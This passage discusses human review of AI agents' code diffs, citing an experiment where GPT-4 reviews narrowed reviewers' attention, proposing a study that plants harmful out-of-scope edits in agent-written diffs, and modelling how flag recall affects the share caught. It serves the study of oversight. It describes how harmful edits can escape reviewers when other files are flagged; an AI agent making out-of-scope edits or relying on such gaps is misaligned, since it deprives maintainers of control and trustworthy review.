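Critics worry that reviewers will treat an unflagged file as approved, and the experiment by Tufano and colleagues supports this concern. In it, 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs, some starting from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4 had identified an average of 42% of the planted problems, yet reviewers who used its review found a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone, and saved no time. They mostly commented on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned, while reviewers without its help covered a wider range of lines.

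This isn't conclusive, because the problems GPT-4 missed may also have been the hardest for people to find. The participants reviewed whole programs written by people, not agents' diffs, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished their own. That would prevent the automated review from influencing the first reading, but a maintainer with dozens of pull requests may not have time to read each one twice.

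An experiment could settle this by measuring how often reviewers find a harmful change that has no flag. Researchers would plant an out-of-scope edit in agent-written diffs and assign reviewers at random to one of these conditions:

- no flags;
- a correct flag on a different file;
- a false flag on a different file;
- a flag on the planted edit itself.

If reviewers found the unflagged edit less often in the second or third condition than in the first, that would mean the flags were narrowing their search. Most of the diffs should contain nothing harmful, as in real work, and each person should review many of them, because reviewers may take time to learn to ignore unflagged files. If each reviewer contributed one result, the experiment would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who find the edit, at the usual 5% significance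 level.

Flags could narrow the search and still be worth using. Let R be the check's recall, a the share of flagged harmful changes that reviewers reject, and b the share of unflagged ones they find when other files have flags. The total share caught is then

R × a + (1 − R) × b.

Suppose reviewers find 50% of harmful changes without flags. With flags, they reject 90% of the flagged harmful changes but find only 30% of the unflagged ones. If the check flags 80% of harmful changes, the total rises to 78%, but if it flags only 10%, the total falls to 36%. With these invented figures, flags help only if the check catches more than a third of the harmful changes.
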